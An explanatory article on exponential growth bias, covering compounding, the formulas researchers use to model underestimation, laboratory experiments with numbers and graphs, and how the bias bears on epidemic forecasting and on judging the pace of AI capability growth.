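# Exponential Growth Bias in Human Judgment and Forecasting

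## What exponential growth is and how people misjudge it

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth when judging it intuitively. People with the bias expect a quantity that grows by a constant percentage, such as a debt or an epidemic, to end up much smaller than it does. Psychologists published the first experiment on it in 1975, and economists and legal scholars later took it up because debts and retirement savings grow exponentially. Interest revived in 2020 with COVID-19, and the bias now also comes up in arguments about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing.

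### Growth by a constant percentage

If a country has 100 cases of an infectious disease and the number doubles every 3 days, it will have 200 cases after 3 days, 400 after 6, and 800 after 9. After 30 days, the number will have doubled ten times, to 102,400.

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage of its current size in each period. This percentage is its growth rate. A quantity that starts at κ and grows at rate ρ per period reaches κ(1 + ρ)<sup>t</sup> after t periods. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. In the example, a doubling time of 3 days means a growth rate of about 26% a day, because 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is almost exactly 2. Either number can therefore be calculated from the other. As a rule of thumb, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, recommend dividing 72 by the growth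 rate in percent to get the doubling time. At 9% a day the rule gives 8 days, which is right. At 26% it gives 2.8 days instead of 3, because it is less accurate at high rates.

Exponential growth comes from compounding, which means growth on earlier growth. In the first three days, the original 100 cases lead to 100 new ones. In the next three days, the original 100 lead to another 100, and the 100 new cases lead to 100 of their own, so the total rises by 200. Savings compound in the same way when they earn interest on past interest.

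To linearize is to ignore compounding and project a process as if it grew by a constant amount. Someone who sees cases rise from 100 to 200 in the first three days and repeats that rise ten times arrives at 1,100 cases on day 30. The true figure is 93 times as large. Repeating the first day's rise of 26 cases thirty times gives only 880, because a daily step ignores more compounding than a three-day step. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, make the general point that dividing time more finely creates more opportunity for compounding and so increases the error. They also show when the error is mild. At 5% growth per period over 20 periods, a straight-line projection falls only about 25% short. The error becomes severe when the growth rate is high or the horizon is long.

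People often use "exponential" to mean "very fast". Schonger and Sele consider this misconception dangerous because people who hold it may not recognize exponential growth in its slow early stages. King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, illustrate the point with an Olympic swimming pool that starts with one drop of water, with the number of drops doubling every 10 seconds. The pool overflows after six minutes, but it is only about 1.5% full at five minutes and half full 10 seconds before the end. Similarly, the epidemic in the example has reached 3,200 cases, about 3% of the final number, halfway through the month, and half of the final number arrives in the last three days.

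On an ordinary graph, the first two weeks of this epidemic look almost flat. A logarithmic scale makes the early growth visible because equal distances on its axis stand for equal multiples, so the step from 100 to 1,000 cases takes up as much room as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Every doubling adds the same height, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a 2021 study of epidemic graphs, began from the hope that viewers could extend such a line correctly by eye. The axis is unfamiliar, though. Most people would expect the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 to stand for 550, but it stands for about 316.

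### Curves that start out alike

No epidemic doubles forever. As King and colleagues explain, the disease runs short of people who can still catch it, and growth slows. The count then follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which starts out exponential, slows and levels off at a ceiling. The standard equation for it is

dy/dt = k(1 − y/L)y

where y is the number of cases, k the growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is small next to L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dy/dt = ky, which is pure exponential growth. As y approaches L the bracket shrinks towards zero, and growth stops.

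Super-exponential growth departs from the exponential in the other direction. Its percentage rate itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 3 days and every later one takes 5% less time than the one before, the doublings crowd together until, on day 60, the formula gives an infinite number of cases. For the 100 cases in the example, the different kinds of growth produce these counts:

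| Day | Straight line | S-shaped (ceiling of 100,000) | Exponential | Super-exponential (each doubling 5% shorter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 6 | 300 | 399 | 400 | 415 |
| 9 | 400 | 794 | 800 | 899 |
| 15 | 600 | 3,100 | 3,200 | 4,900 |
| 21 | 800 | 11,400 | 12,800 | 33,700 |
| 30 | 1,100 | 50,600 | 102,400 | 1,169,000 |

On day 6 the three curved paths are within a few cases of one another. On day 9 the highest is still only 13% above the lowest, a gap that patchy testing could easily hide. By day 30 the highest is 23 times the lowest.

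Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that even accurate early data reveal a good deal about the growth rate but almost nothing about the ceiling or when growth will begin to slow. In their extreme case, growth is fully exponential until it is halfway to the ceiling, then slows. Two such epidemics that started alike and grew at the same rate, one with a ceiling of 100,000 and the other with a ceiling of 10 million, would have identical counts up to 50,000 cases, and even perfect data from below that level could not distinguish them. Forecasters who fit S-shaped curves anyway tend to place the turning point close to the present. One forecast from July 2020 put the worldwide peak of COVID-19 in late October of that year, with 14.12 million infections in total; by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that. This forecast also underestimated growth,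 but the error came from fitting the wrong curve with a computer and had little to do with intuition.

Extrapolating an acceleration can fail just as badly. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates of world population and found that growth was speeding up. The population was then doubling about every 30 years. Shendruk (2026) recounts in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under their formula, the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025, and the population would become infinite on November 13, 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke and that the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Yakovenko (2025), in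 *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, re-examined estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that population did grow faster than exponentially, and that from about 1700 it followed a curve that would reach infinity around 2030. Shendruk compared the 1960 formula with the actual figures and found that it held up until the 1990s and failed after that.

### Underestimating, and drawing a straight line

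Researchers use the term "exponential growth bias" for two separate claims, that people underestimate exponential growth and that they linearize it. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define the bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". Schonger and Sele define it by underestimation alone, and they report a dispute over whether people think linearly, linearize, or do something else. Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, adopt Stango and Zinman's definition for a planned review of the research, and then describe nonexperts as underestimating growth and assuming it to be linear, as if one implied the other.

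People can underestimate exponential growth without treating it as linear. Someone who answers 1,100 for day 30 of the example epidemic has assumed linear growth. Someone who answers 20,000 has allowed for a good deal of compounding, but the answer is still five times too low.

Levy and Tasoff's experiment offers an estimate of how common each pattern is. They asked a nationally representative panel of Americans about the future value of assets, paid them for accuracy and let them use calculators. Of the 561 people whose perception they could estimate, 33% matched the straight line exactly and 4% were correct. Close to half fell between the two, and the rest were below the straight line or above the true curve. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) describes an earlier study in which participants explained how they had reached their estimates. About a third had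 multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods. Others had done the same and then added something for compounding, usually too little, and some had guessed or miscalculated.

The two figures of one third measure different things, so they don't confirm each other. Levy and Tasoff fitted one of several mathematical models to people's answers, and such a model can match an answer without describing the reasoning behind it. The claim that people underestimate exponential growth is better supported than the claim that they project it in a straight line, and straight-line projection describes a large minority of people.

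Judging exponential growth as a straight line can also produce overestimates. Lammers, Crusius and Gast, in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), asked Americans in March 2020 to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average estimates lay nearly on a straight line, and they were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. If cases grow exponentially from 100 on day 0 to 3,200 on day 15, someone who joins the two points with a straight line will put about 1,650 cases at the midpoint, where the true number is 566. Extended to day 30, the same line gives 6,300, when the true number is 102,400, so the same mistake can lead a person to overestimate the recent past and badly underestimate the near future.

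People who underestimate exponential growth also overestimate how long a quantity will take to reach a given level. If 100 cases double every three days, the count reaches 102,400 on day 30. Someone who instead adds 100 cases every three days will expect it to reach that level on day 3,069, more than eight years away. For anyone who has to prepare for that level, misjudging the time may matter more than misjudging the count.

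### Why the bias comes up in discussions of AI

At least one prominent measure of AI ability has been rising exponentially. METR, a research nonprofit, records how long software engineers need for a set of tasks, then estimates the length of task that each AI system completes on its own half the time. METR released a graph of these estimates in March 2025 and extended it until May 2026. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the graph as showing an exponential increase.

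Unlike a count of disease cases, task length is only a stand-in for what it is used to measure, which is AI ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of task length do not mean equal progress. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. It is also hard to tell this early in the curve whether growth is exponential or S-shaped. A competing analysis, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and predicts a plateau in the near future. Its curve fits the data more closely than METR's exponential, but it has more adjustable parameters, which makes a close fit easier. S-shaped fits also tend to place the turning point near the present, which is another reason for doubt. Nguyen and Fithian, whose data run three months past that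 analysis, do not challenge the exponential trend.

The bias also matters because AI progress may become self-accelerating, meaning that it speeds up as AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Better systems would do more of the research and produce still better systems sooner, so the growth rate itself would rise as long as nothing else held the work back. The early signs of this process may be small even when the growth rate is already high. In the example epidemic, the super-exponential path is only 99 cases ahead of the exponential one on day 9, but more than a million ahead on day 30. Observers who went by the day-9 totals would see little unusual, and those who extrapolated linearly would expect far fewer cases than either path produces.

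That is an inference from the bias, and the evidence for the bias comes mostly from quantities with a constant growth rate. Teichman and Zamir note that researchers have rarely studied how people judge other kinds of accelerating growth, and they only suspect that the errors are similar. Self-accelerating AI progress would be one of those less studied cases, since its growth rate would not stay constant.

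## Mathematical models of the bias

To measure how badly people underestimate exponential growth, researchers need a formula that links the true value of a growing quantity to the value a biased person would give. Psychologists proposed one in 1975 for people who see a series of numbers or a graph and guess how it continues. Economists proposed another in the 2010s for people who know an interest rate and estimate the future value of savings or a debt. The formulas give very different answers for a dollar that earns 10% a year for 40 years, which grows to $45.26.

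### Counting only part of the exponent

The 1975 formula comes from Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, who ran the first experiment on the bias. It starts from a series that follows

y = e<sup>bx</sup>

where x counts the periods, b sets the speed of growth and e is the constant 2.718. Each value is e<sup>b</sup> times the one before, so growth of 10% per period corresponds to a b of 0.095. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that people extrapolate such a series as if it were

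y = (αe<sup>βb</sup>)<sup>x</sup>

The exponent share, β, is the fraction of the true exponent that a person takes into account. The other parameter, α, scales the answer by the same factor however fast the series grows. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, interpret α as a willingness to produce large numbers. Both α and β equal 1 for someone who extrapolates correctly.

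Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that β was about 0.20 for most people when the series appeared as numbers and 0.04 when it appeared as a graph. A person with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 treats five periods of growth as if they were one. The series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 reaches 22,026 five steps after 148, but this person expects 403, which is the value one step after 148. With a β of 0.04, the person would expect 181.

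For a dollar growing at 10% a year, the person treats 40 years of growth as eight and expects $2.14. That is less than half of the $5.00 that simple interest would produce (the original dollar plus 40 payments of 10 cents).

Because α is inside the bracket, it compounds too. Raising it from 1 to 1.1 increases the 40-year answer from $2.14 to $97, more than twice the correct amount. Schonger and Sele put α outside the bracket, where it multiplies the result only once, so the same change gives $2.36. Values of α from papers that use different versions therefore aren't comparable. Stango and Zinman avoided the problem in their work on household finance by setting α to 1.

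α can also change without β. Wagenaar and Timmers showed students the same stretch of a curve as three, five or seven numbers. Answers were about three times as high with three numbers as with seven, but only α rose. β stayed near zero throughout, so students who saw fewer, larger jumps were no more sensitive to the growth rate.

### Letting part of the interest compound

Levy and Tasoff start from a stated interest rate, i, and give the perceived future value of one dollar as

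perceived value = Π(1 + a·i) + Σ(1 − a)·i

where Π means multiplying over all the periods and Σ means adding over them. When the rate is the same in each of t periods, this becomes (1 + a·i)<sup>t</sup> + (1 − a)·i·t. The accuracy parameter, a, runs from 0 for someone who ignores compounding to 1 for someone who judges it correctly.

They explain the formula as if the person kept two accounts. If a is 0.6, about the average in their survey, the person puts 6 cents of the first year's 10 cents of interest into an account that compounds at 6% a year and the other 4 cents into an account that earns nothing. After 40 years the first account holds $10.29 and the second $1.60, so the person expects $11.89. If a is 0, all the interest goes into the second account and the person expects $5.00. Schonger and Sele describe the formula as a weighted average of the correct answer and the straight line,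 but that average would be $29.16 when a is 0.6.

Levy and Tasoff prefer their formula partly because it predicts no error in the first period. Nothing has compounded after one period, so a person who only neglects compounding should answer correctly. About three-quarters of their subjects correctly said that $100 at 4% becomes $104 after one period, whereas the older formula, with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1, gives $100.79.

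Their formula also covers people who ignore compounding altogether, as about a third of their subjects did. No fixed β describes such people. At 10% a year, matching linear growth requires a β of 0.73 over 10 years but 0.42 over 40, so someone who always ignored compounding would appear more biased over longer horizons.

Levy and Tasoff claim another advantage for shrinking quantities, but the evidence for it is less clear. An asset that loses 10% a year is worth 59% of its original value after five years. They calculate that someone who ignores compounding would say 50%, while the older formula with a β of 0.20 predicts 90%. When they asked about negative interest rates, twice as many people answered too low as too high.

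Timmers and Wagenaar asked students to continue declining series of numbers. For series that started near 1,000, the values they fitted to the median student give answers that are too low when the decline is slower than about 17% per period and too high when it is faster. The straight line can't explain the second error, because on a steep decline it soon drops below zero. Levy and Tasoff's formula has the same defect, because it implies that someone who ignores compounding would value an asset that loses 10% per period at below zero after 11 periods.

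Unlike the older formula, theirs can also handle a rate that varies. Suppose an asset earns 60% and 0% in alternate periods. Someone who ignores compounding averages the two and treats the asset as earning 30% every period, but the equivalent constant rate is 26.5%. In one of their questions, gains and losses cancelled out exactly, but 58% of people thought the asset would grow.

### Longer horizons, higher rates and shorter periods

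Under either formula, the error grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. The table gives the value each kind of person would expect from one dollar at 10% a year.

| Years | Correct value | a = 0.6 | a = 0 (straight line) | β = 0.2, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.10 | $1.10 | $1.10 | $1.02 |
| 10 | $2.59 | $2.19 | $2.00 | $1.21 |
| 20 | $6.73 | $4.01 | $3.00 | $1.46 |
| 40 | $45.26 | $11.89 | $5.00 | $2.14 |
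| 80 | $2,048.40 | $109.00 | $9.00 | $4.59 |

The person with an a of 0.6 expects 60% of the true value at 20 years, 26% at 40 and 5% at 80. In the long run, this person expects the money to grow 6% a year and double about every 12 years instead of every 7. The person with a β of 0.2 expects it to double steadily, but only every 36 years, and this estimate stays below the straight line until year 144.

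Raising the rate has a similar effect. At 20% a year for 40 years, the correct value is $1,470. The person with an a of 0.6 expects $96, about 7% of the correct value.

Levy and Tasoff's formula also implies that people underestimate a small, fast-growing part of a larger total. In their example, someone holds $100 at 12% and $1,000 at 1%. The combined return in the first period is 2%, and a person who ignores compounding expects the total to grow by 2% of the starting amount each period, reaching $1,980 after 40 periods. The actual total would be about $10,800, most of it from the original $100.

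Levy and Tasoff assume that people calculate growth correctly over one period and make errors only when they combine several, so their model's predictions depend on the stated length of a period. A dollar that grows to $45.26 over 40 years can be described as earning 0.8% a month, 10% a year, 159% a decade or 4,426% over the full term. Someone who ignores compounding would expect $4.83, $5.00, $7.37 and $45.26 respectively. The older formula with α set to 1 gives $2.14 in all four cases.

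Levy and Tasoff therefore expect lenders to quote interest rates over short periods and sellers of investments to quote returns over long ones. They cite a British payday lender that advertised "1 percent per day", and savings products advertised as returning 30% over five years rather than 5.4% a year. At 1% a day, a debt of $1 grows to $37.78 in a year. Someone who ignores compounding expects $4.65, and even someone with a = 0.9 underestimates the debt by about 30%.

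This sensitivity makes the formula harder to use when no growth rate is stated. The formula requires a period length, so a researcher applying it to a graph has to assume what the viewer treats as one period.

### Predicting answers and describing thought

Schonger and Sele separate "as-if" models, which are meant only to predict people's answers, from "as-is" models, which are meant to describe how people think. Levy and Tasoff say that their two accounts are not meant literally, so theirs is an as-if model. It may still come close to describing how someone who ignores compounding thinks, since people can multiply 40 by 10% in their heads. But people are unlikely to get $11.89 by calculating 1.06<sup>40</sup> and adding $1.60.

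Wagenaar and Timmers made a stronger claim for the 1975 formula. They found that people who extrapolated a series one year at a time multiplied by the same factor at each step, and concluded that people "use the correct rule but the wrong parameters".

Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, disputed the idea that people use the exponential formula with wrong numbers. He used data from the psychologist Gideon Keren, who had told Canadian subjects that an object cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in successive years, and that inflation was 70% a year. The price 13 years later would be $2,971, but the median answer was $20.70. To get that answer from the exponential formula, one has to replace the $3.00 with $5.73 and the 13 years with 2.43. Jones saw no reason why people would do this when they had been given the right numbers. He proposed that they instead extend the simplest curve that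 bends upwards, a quadratic, whose yearly increases grow by a constant amount. A quadratic fitted to the four prices gives $55.

Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, replied that the existing data could not decide between the two accounts. He interpreted α as a deliberate correction, in which people sense that growth is faster than their first estimate allows and raise their answer, but not by enough. He also objected that the quadratic has three fitted parameters, while the exponential formula has two. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Jones fitted his three parameters to the prices participants saw, whereas α and β are fitted to the answers they are supposed to explain.

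Wagenaar and Timmers had already tested an earlier version of Jones's idea, in which people who see more numbers extend a more complicated curve through them. Such curves climb faster, so answers should have risen with the number of data points, but they fell. Declining series are a problem for the quadratic itself, because a quadratic fitted to a steep decline soon turns back up, while Timmers and Wagenaar's median student expected the numbers to keep falling. For graphs, however, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and concluded that they sometimes mistake a noisy exponential curve for a quadratic one.

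Levy and Tasoff's formula can't account for the median answer to Keren's question either. The lowest answer it allows for an a between 0 and 1 is the straight-line answer, $30.30, and the median subject answered below that. By their definition, the straight line is the most extreme form of the bias, so a lower answer must include some other mistake. Each formula works best on the kind of question it was built for, which is stated rates for Levy and Tasoff's and steep series that people continue by eye for Wagenaar and Sagaria's.

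Neither formula distinguishes people who don't understand compounding from people who understand it but can't do the calculation. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) tried to measure these two sources of error separately by asking business students the same 14 questions twice, first without a pocket calculator and then with one. They attributed any error that remained with the calculator to misunderstanding or to the complexity of the question.

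### When growth depends on chance

Both formulas assume that the growth rate is known. *Hidden skewness* (Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues, 2016) extends the straight-line model, equivalent to an a of 0, to assets whose growth is partly random. In one experiment, an asset worth 10,000 either gained 70% or lost 60% in each of 12 periods, with equal chances. The average change is a gain of 5% per period, so the mean outcome is 10,000 × 1.05<sup>12</sup>, or about 17,960. The median outcome has six gains and six losses. Each pair of a gain and a loss multiplies the value by 1.7 × 0.4 = 0.68, so six pairs leave about 989.

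A few very lucky runs account for the difference. Twelve gains in a row would turn the 10,000 into 5.8 million, and although the chance of this is only 1 in 4,096, it adds about 1,400 to the mean. Someone who ignores compounding adds the gains and losses instead of multiplying them, so the possible outcomes they calculate are spread symmetrically around 16,000, which is both the mean and the median.

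Ensthaler and colleagues offered participants €20 for correctly betting on the range in which the asset would finish. The best bet was below 6,400, where the asset had an 80% chance of finishing, but only 6% of participants chose it. The most popular range, chosen by 43%, was between 12,800 and 19,200.

In another experiment, 127 students in Berlin named the most likely final value for each of two assets that started at 100 and changed over 12 periods. For these assets, the most likely final value is also the median.

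| Equally likely changes per period | Most likely final value | Straight-line answer | Participants' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| +70% or −60% | 9.89 | 160 | 87% too high |
| +40% or −30% | 88.58 | 160 | 70% too high |
| +7.5% or +2.5% | 178.97 | 160 | 57% too low |
| +80% or +10% | 6,025 | 640 | 89% too low |

The first three assets all grow 5% per period on average and differ only in how much they swing. The straight-line answer is the same for all three, but the true value ranges from about 10 to 179. Ignoring compounding therefore leads people to overestimate the typical result when swings are large and underestimate it when average growth is high. The 57% in the third row is not significantly different from 50%, which fits the model's prediction of a small error there.

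A longer horizon made overestimates more common. Ensthaler and colleagues gave students in London an asset that started at 100 and rose or fell by about 20% in each period. Its median value was 89 after 14 periods and 30 after 140. Over five rounds, 55% to 69% of the students with the 14-period horizon overestimated the median, compared with 79% to 93% of those with the 140-period horizon. Nearly all the students with the longer horizon also expected too narrow a range of outcomes, even though they had calculators and saw a sample result after every round.

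## Laboratory experiments with numbers, graphs and pictures

In the first experiment on the bias, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) gave people pollution index values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for five successive years and asked what the index would be five years later. Ninety percent of subjects gave answers below half of 22,026, the exponential value the researchers counted as correct.

People did even worse when they saw a curve instead of a table of numbers, and they did no better working forward one year at a time than making a single five-year jump. According to Timmers and Wagenaar, subjects who came closer to the expected answer did so by choosing larger numbers in general, largely regardless of how fast a series grew.

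Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls one seminal and increasingly cited study in this field "seriously flawed". Hamann takes the case as a reminder that even experienced researchers readily underestimate exponential dynamics, and as a warning not to carry such errors forward for decades. A mistake of this kind is a reason to distrust exact percentages from the early experiments, but a weaker reason to doubt that people underestimate exponential growth. Other experimenters have found the same underestimation with different materials, and some of them told people the growth rate, which leaves little room to argue about the right answer.

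### Series that shrink

Timmers and Wagenaar wondered whether people would do better if growth were presented as decline. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found that people estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 much better than 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 8, because the early products are large and suggest a large result. Many kinds of growth can also be described as decline. When prices rise, a dollar buys less petrol each year, and when a population grows, there is less land per person. In reverse, the pollution series would start at 22,026 and fall to 403 in the fifth year and 3 in the tenth.

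In their 1977 experiment, 35 students in Utrecht saw 21 series that declined from 1971 to 1975. They had 30 seconds for each and were told to guess, not calculate. One group predicted the value in 1980, and about a quarter of this group got it right. For a series that started at 625,000 and lost 63% a year, the researchers' fitted values imply that the median student would answer about 360, nearly five times the correct value of 77. The equivalent answer for the rising pollution series was 403, which is 55 times smaller than the correct value of 22,026. The least accurate quarter of the students did no better with declining series than with rising ones.

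A second group had to say when each series would fall to a stated level, and the right answer was always 1980. These students did better than the first group. In every set of series, three-quarters of their answers were 1982 or earlier.

Some of the improvement came from the reversed task being easier. The first five values cover 98% of the distance to the final value in the reversed pollution series, but less than 1% in the rising series. In the reversed series, no sensible answer can be below zero either. Timmers and Wagenaar compared the rising task to a test of strength in which everyone has to lift 1,000 kilograms. Such a test can't distinguish the strong from the weak because everyone fails.

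Graphs needed a different method, because a steeply declining curve soon lies so close to the axis that good and bad guesses look the same. Timmers and Wagenaar drew 72 graphs, each with one rising and one falling curve, and asked 27 students which curve would reach the edge first. In every graph, one curve steepened and the other flattened out, but both would reach the edge at the same moment. Even so, 67% of the judgments favoured the curve that flattened out. The preference was strong for sharply bent curves and absent for the gentlest ones. People who extended both curves as straight lines would make the same choices.

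### More observations, lower answers

Wagenaar and Timmers found that people did worse when shown more of the data. They showed 128 psychology students in Leiden the same stretch of growth as three numbers (3, 20, 148), as five or as seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). Each student had 20 seconds per problem and worked on four such series, mixed with 12 decoys.

The researchers also tested whether people extend the simplest polynomial (a curve built from powers of time, such as a quadratic) that passes through all the numbers. The table gives the predictions for the series above. The last column comes from the lines they fitted to the students' answers.

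| Numbers shown | Simplest polynomial | Exponential | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 737 | 8,100 | 780 |
| 5 | 2,625 | 8,100 | 440 |
| 7 | 4,035 | 8,100 | 320 |

When people see three numbers, their typical answer is close to the value predicted by the quadratic through those numbers. With five or seven numbers, it is far below the value predicted by the polynomial through all of them. Wagenaar and Timmers proposed instead that people judge growth from a few differences between neighbouring numbers, which get smaller when the same growth is shown with more numbers. The number of years that the data supposedly covered had no detectable effect on the answers.

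The correct answer in this experiment was less clear than the table suggests. The question gave observations from "the last five years", for example, and asked for the value after another five. Wagenaar and Timmers counted four steps beyond the last number, which gives 8,100. Someone who took the five numbers as yearly values would count five steps and get 22,026. The students' estimates were far below both answers, but the size of their error depends on which answer a researcher treats as correct.

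In experiments published in 1979, Wagenaar and Timmers used duckweed spreading over a pond instead of numbers, and also found that people extrapolated worse when they had more observations. Anyone who follows a growing quantity closely is in a similar position, because each new observation differs only a little from the last.

### What people learn from inflation

Jones also used the quadratic to explain how experience changes people's answers. In the price experiments, Keren had tested Israelis who had recently lived through high inflation and Canadians who had experienced only low inflation. The Canadians' answers lay below the quadratic that Jones fitted to the prices, and the Israelis' answers lay above it. Jones concluded that people start from something like a quadratic and learn from experience that prices can rise faster.

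Keren replied that the quadratic had no special role in this pattern, because an exponential benchmark, if lowered far enough, would also fall between the two groups. Both sides agreed that people who had lived with high inflation gave higher answers. The Israelis' answers still fell short of exponential growth.

### Seeing the curve or producing the number

Wagenaar and Timmers divided extrapolation into two stages. A person first works out the rule behind the data and then applies it to find later values, and can make errors at either stage.

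Experiments by Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene in 2022 provide some of the best evidence on where exponential growth bias enters people's judgments. The 521 participants extended linear and exponential graphs, either by pointing to a position or by giving a number. The researchers also varied the scale of the axis and whether the data followed the curve exactly or scattered around it.

People extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, but they underestimated noisy exponential growth whether they answered by pointing or by giving a number. Difficulty with large numbers can't fully explain this, because pointing doesn't require giving a number. A general reluctance to guess high can't fully explain it either, because it would have affected the straight lines too.

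The bias was smaller when the exponential curve had no noise, which suggests that part of the error comes from failing to recognise the curve. If people only occasionally mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic, as Ciccione and colleagues concluded, Jones's account applies to some judgments but does not describe how people usually extrapolate. That mistake also doesn't explain all of the error, because someone who recognises an exponential curve still has to extend it by eye past the last data point and can fall short. The bias was also smaller on a logarithmic scale and among people who knew more mathematics, but that knowledge could help with either recognising the curve or extending it.

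Straight lines may be easy because people see them as objects. In *La perception des tendances et des courbes*, a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2025) describes experiments in which people judged the trend in a scatter of dots. Their judgments followed the long axis of the cloud, as if they were judging which way a stick was pointing. This line is slightly steeper than the one a standard statistical regression gives, so people slightly overestimate growth on noisy straight lines. In brain scans, judging a trend activated part of a region that also responds when people judge the orientation of tools. The same method would not work on an exponential curve, which has no single orientation, though this is an inference because the experiments Dehaene describes used straight trends.

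Some research finds that people are biased even when they extrapolate simple relationships. In an older experiment by Kwantes and Neal, participants estimated one quantity from another, and their answers were too low outside the range they had learned. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) reproduces this with ERMI, a computer model trained on problems that a language model generated. This bias may account for some underestimation when people answer in numbers. But the model's bias was much stronger below the learned range than above it, so it is unlikely to explain much of the error on rising curves, which people have to extend upwards.

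### Choosing the faster curve

Many decisions require only a comparison, such as which of two outbreaks will fill the hospitals first. Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu (2024), in *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, asked 640 people, mostly students and graduates, to make such comparisons. Each participant saw two graphs covering 20 weeks that ended at the same height but had different shapes (accelerating, straight or flattening out). Some participants judged which of two music videos was more likely to go viral. Others judged which of two countries, each with 2 million of its 10 million people vaccinated, would reach 75% first.

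Between 57% and 67% chose correctly, depending on the pair of shapes, when guessing would have given 50%. Extending the curves by their formulas gives very different dates for reaching the vaccination target: week 31 for the accelerating curve, week 75 for the straight line and week 281 for the flattening curve.

Of the 604 people who explained their choice, 368 mentioned the rate of increase, and 95% of them chose correctly. Another 82 had looked at the early or middle part of the graph, where the flattening curve is ahead, and only two of them were right. A further 85 relied on general knowledge, for instance that a country does better to start vaccinating early, and 80% of them were wrong. The researchers judged answers by continuing the curves mathematically, so someone who doubted that a vaccination campaign could keep accelerating would also have been marked wrong.

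A second experiment, with 545 people, included a group who had to estimate each curve's value at week 25 before choosing. Among the 42 who saw the accelerating and flattening curves for vaccinations, 35 put the flattening curve in the correct quarter of the answer scale, but only 19 did so for the accelerating one. The other 23 must have placed it too low, because its correct value, 3.9 million, was almost at the top of the scale. That left hardly any room to guess too high, so the scale exaggerates the bias. Still, the result fits the older experiments. Many people can tell that an accelerating curve will end up higher, but not by how much.

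The 1977 graph experiment seems to contradict this, because students favoured the curve that flattened out. But Timmers and Wagenaar had drawn their curves so that, if continued, they would reach the edge at the same time, so the flattening curve was already much closer to it when the drawing stopped. In the 2024 graphs both curves stopped at the same height, so the steeper one had no gap to make up.

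The curve that Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu call exponential actually grows with the cube of time, so it accelerates but its percentage growth rate falls. From week 20, the total takes about five weeks to double and more than six to double again, whereas an exponential curve would take the same time for both. The flattening curve, which they call saturating, follows the square root of time and never reaches a ceiling. These differences don't change which curve is the correct choice, but they mean that the experiment tested how people judge acceleration in general, not exponential growth specifically.

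### When the exponential answer is the right one

The mislabelled cubic points to a larger problem with these experiments. Jones objected that no continuation of a series is "correct" unless people know the rule that generated it. The pollution index of 1975 could have continued in any of these ways:

| Continuation after 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | Value five years later |
|---|---|
| The last yearly increase (93) repeats | 613 |
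| Simplest polynomial through all five values | 4,353 |
| S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 10,000 | 6,910 |
| Exponential | 22,026 |

Rounded to whole numbers, the polynomial, the S-shaped curve and the exponential all give the same five values. Someone who chose the polynomial or the S-shaped curve and calculated perfectly would still have been among the 90% who answered below half the expected value. The S-shaped curve may even be the better choice for pollution because, as Schonger and Sele point out, most or all processes described as exponential have limits.

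Researchers can rule out some of these alternatives in their instructions. Timmers and Wagenaar asked what would happen if nothing stopped the trend, and in the 1978 question, the process "goes on uninhibited". Such wording excludes a ceiling but not the polynomial, which also rises without limit.

The objection casts more doubt on the size of the 1975 error than on its existence. An answer of about 400, typical of people who take in a fifth of the exponent, is below even the 613 that results from repeating the last increase. It is defensible only if growth was expected to slow almost immediately, even though it had sped up every year. An answer of 5,000 is much easier to defend, although it would also be a gross underestimate by the researchers' standard.

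The exponential answer is clearly correct when people know the growth rate and know that it will stay constant. Keren's question about 70% inflation met this condition, and the median answer was still less than a hundredth of the correct price. Schonger and Sele told 116 people that cases of an infectious disease were growing by 9% a day. The correct number after 30 days was about 13,000, the median answer was 5,000, and 65% of the answers were too low.

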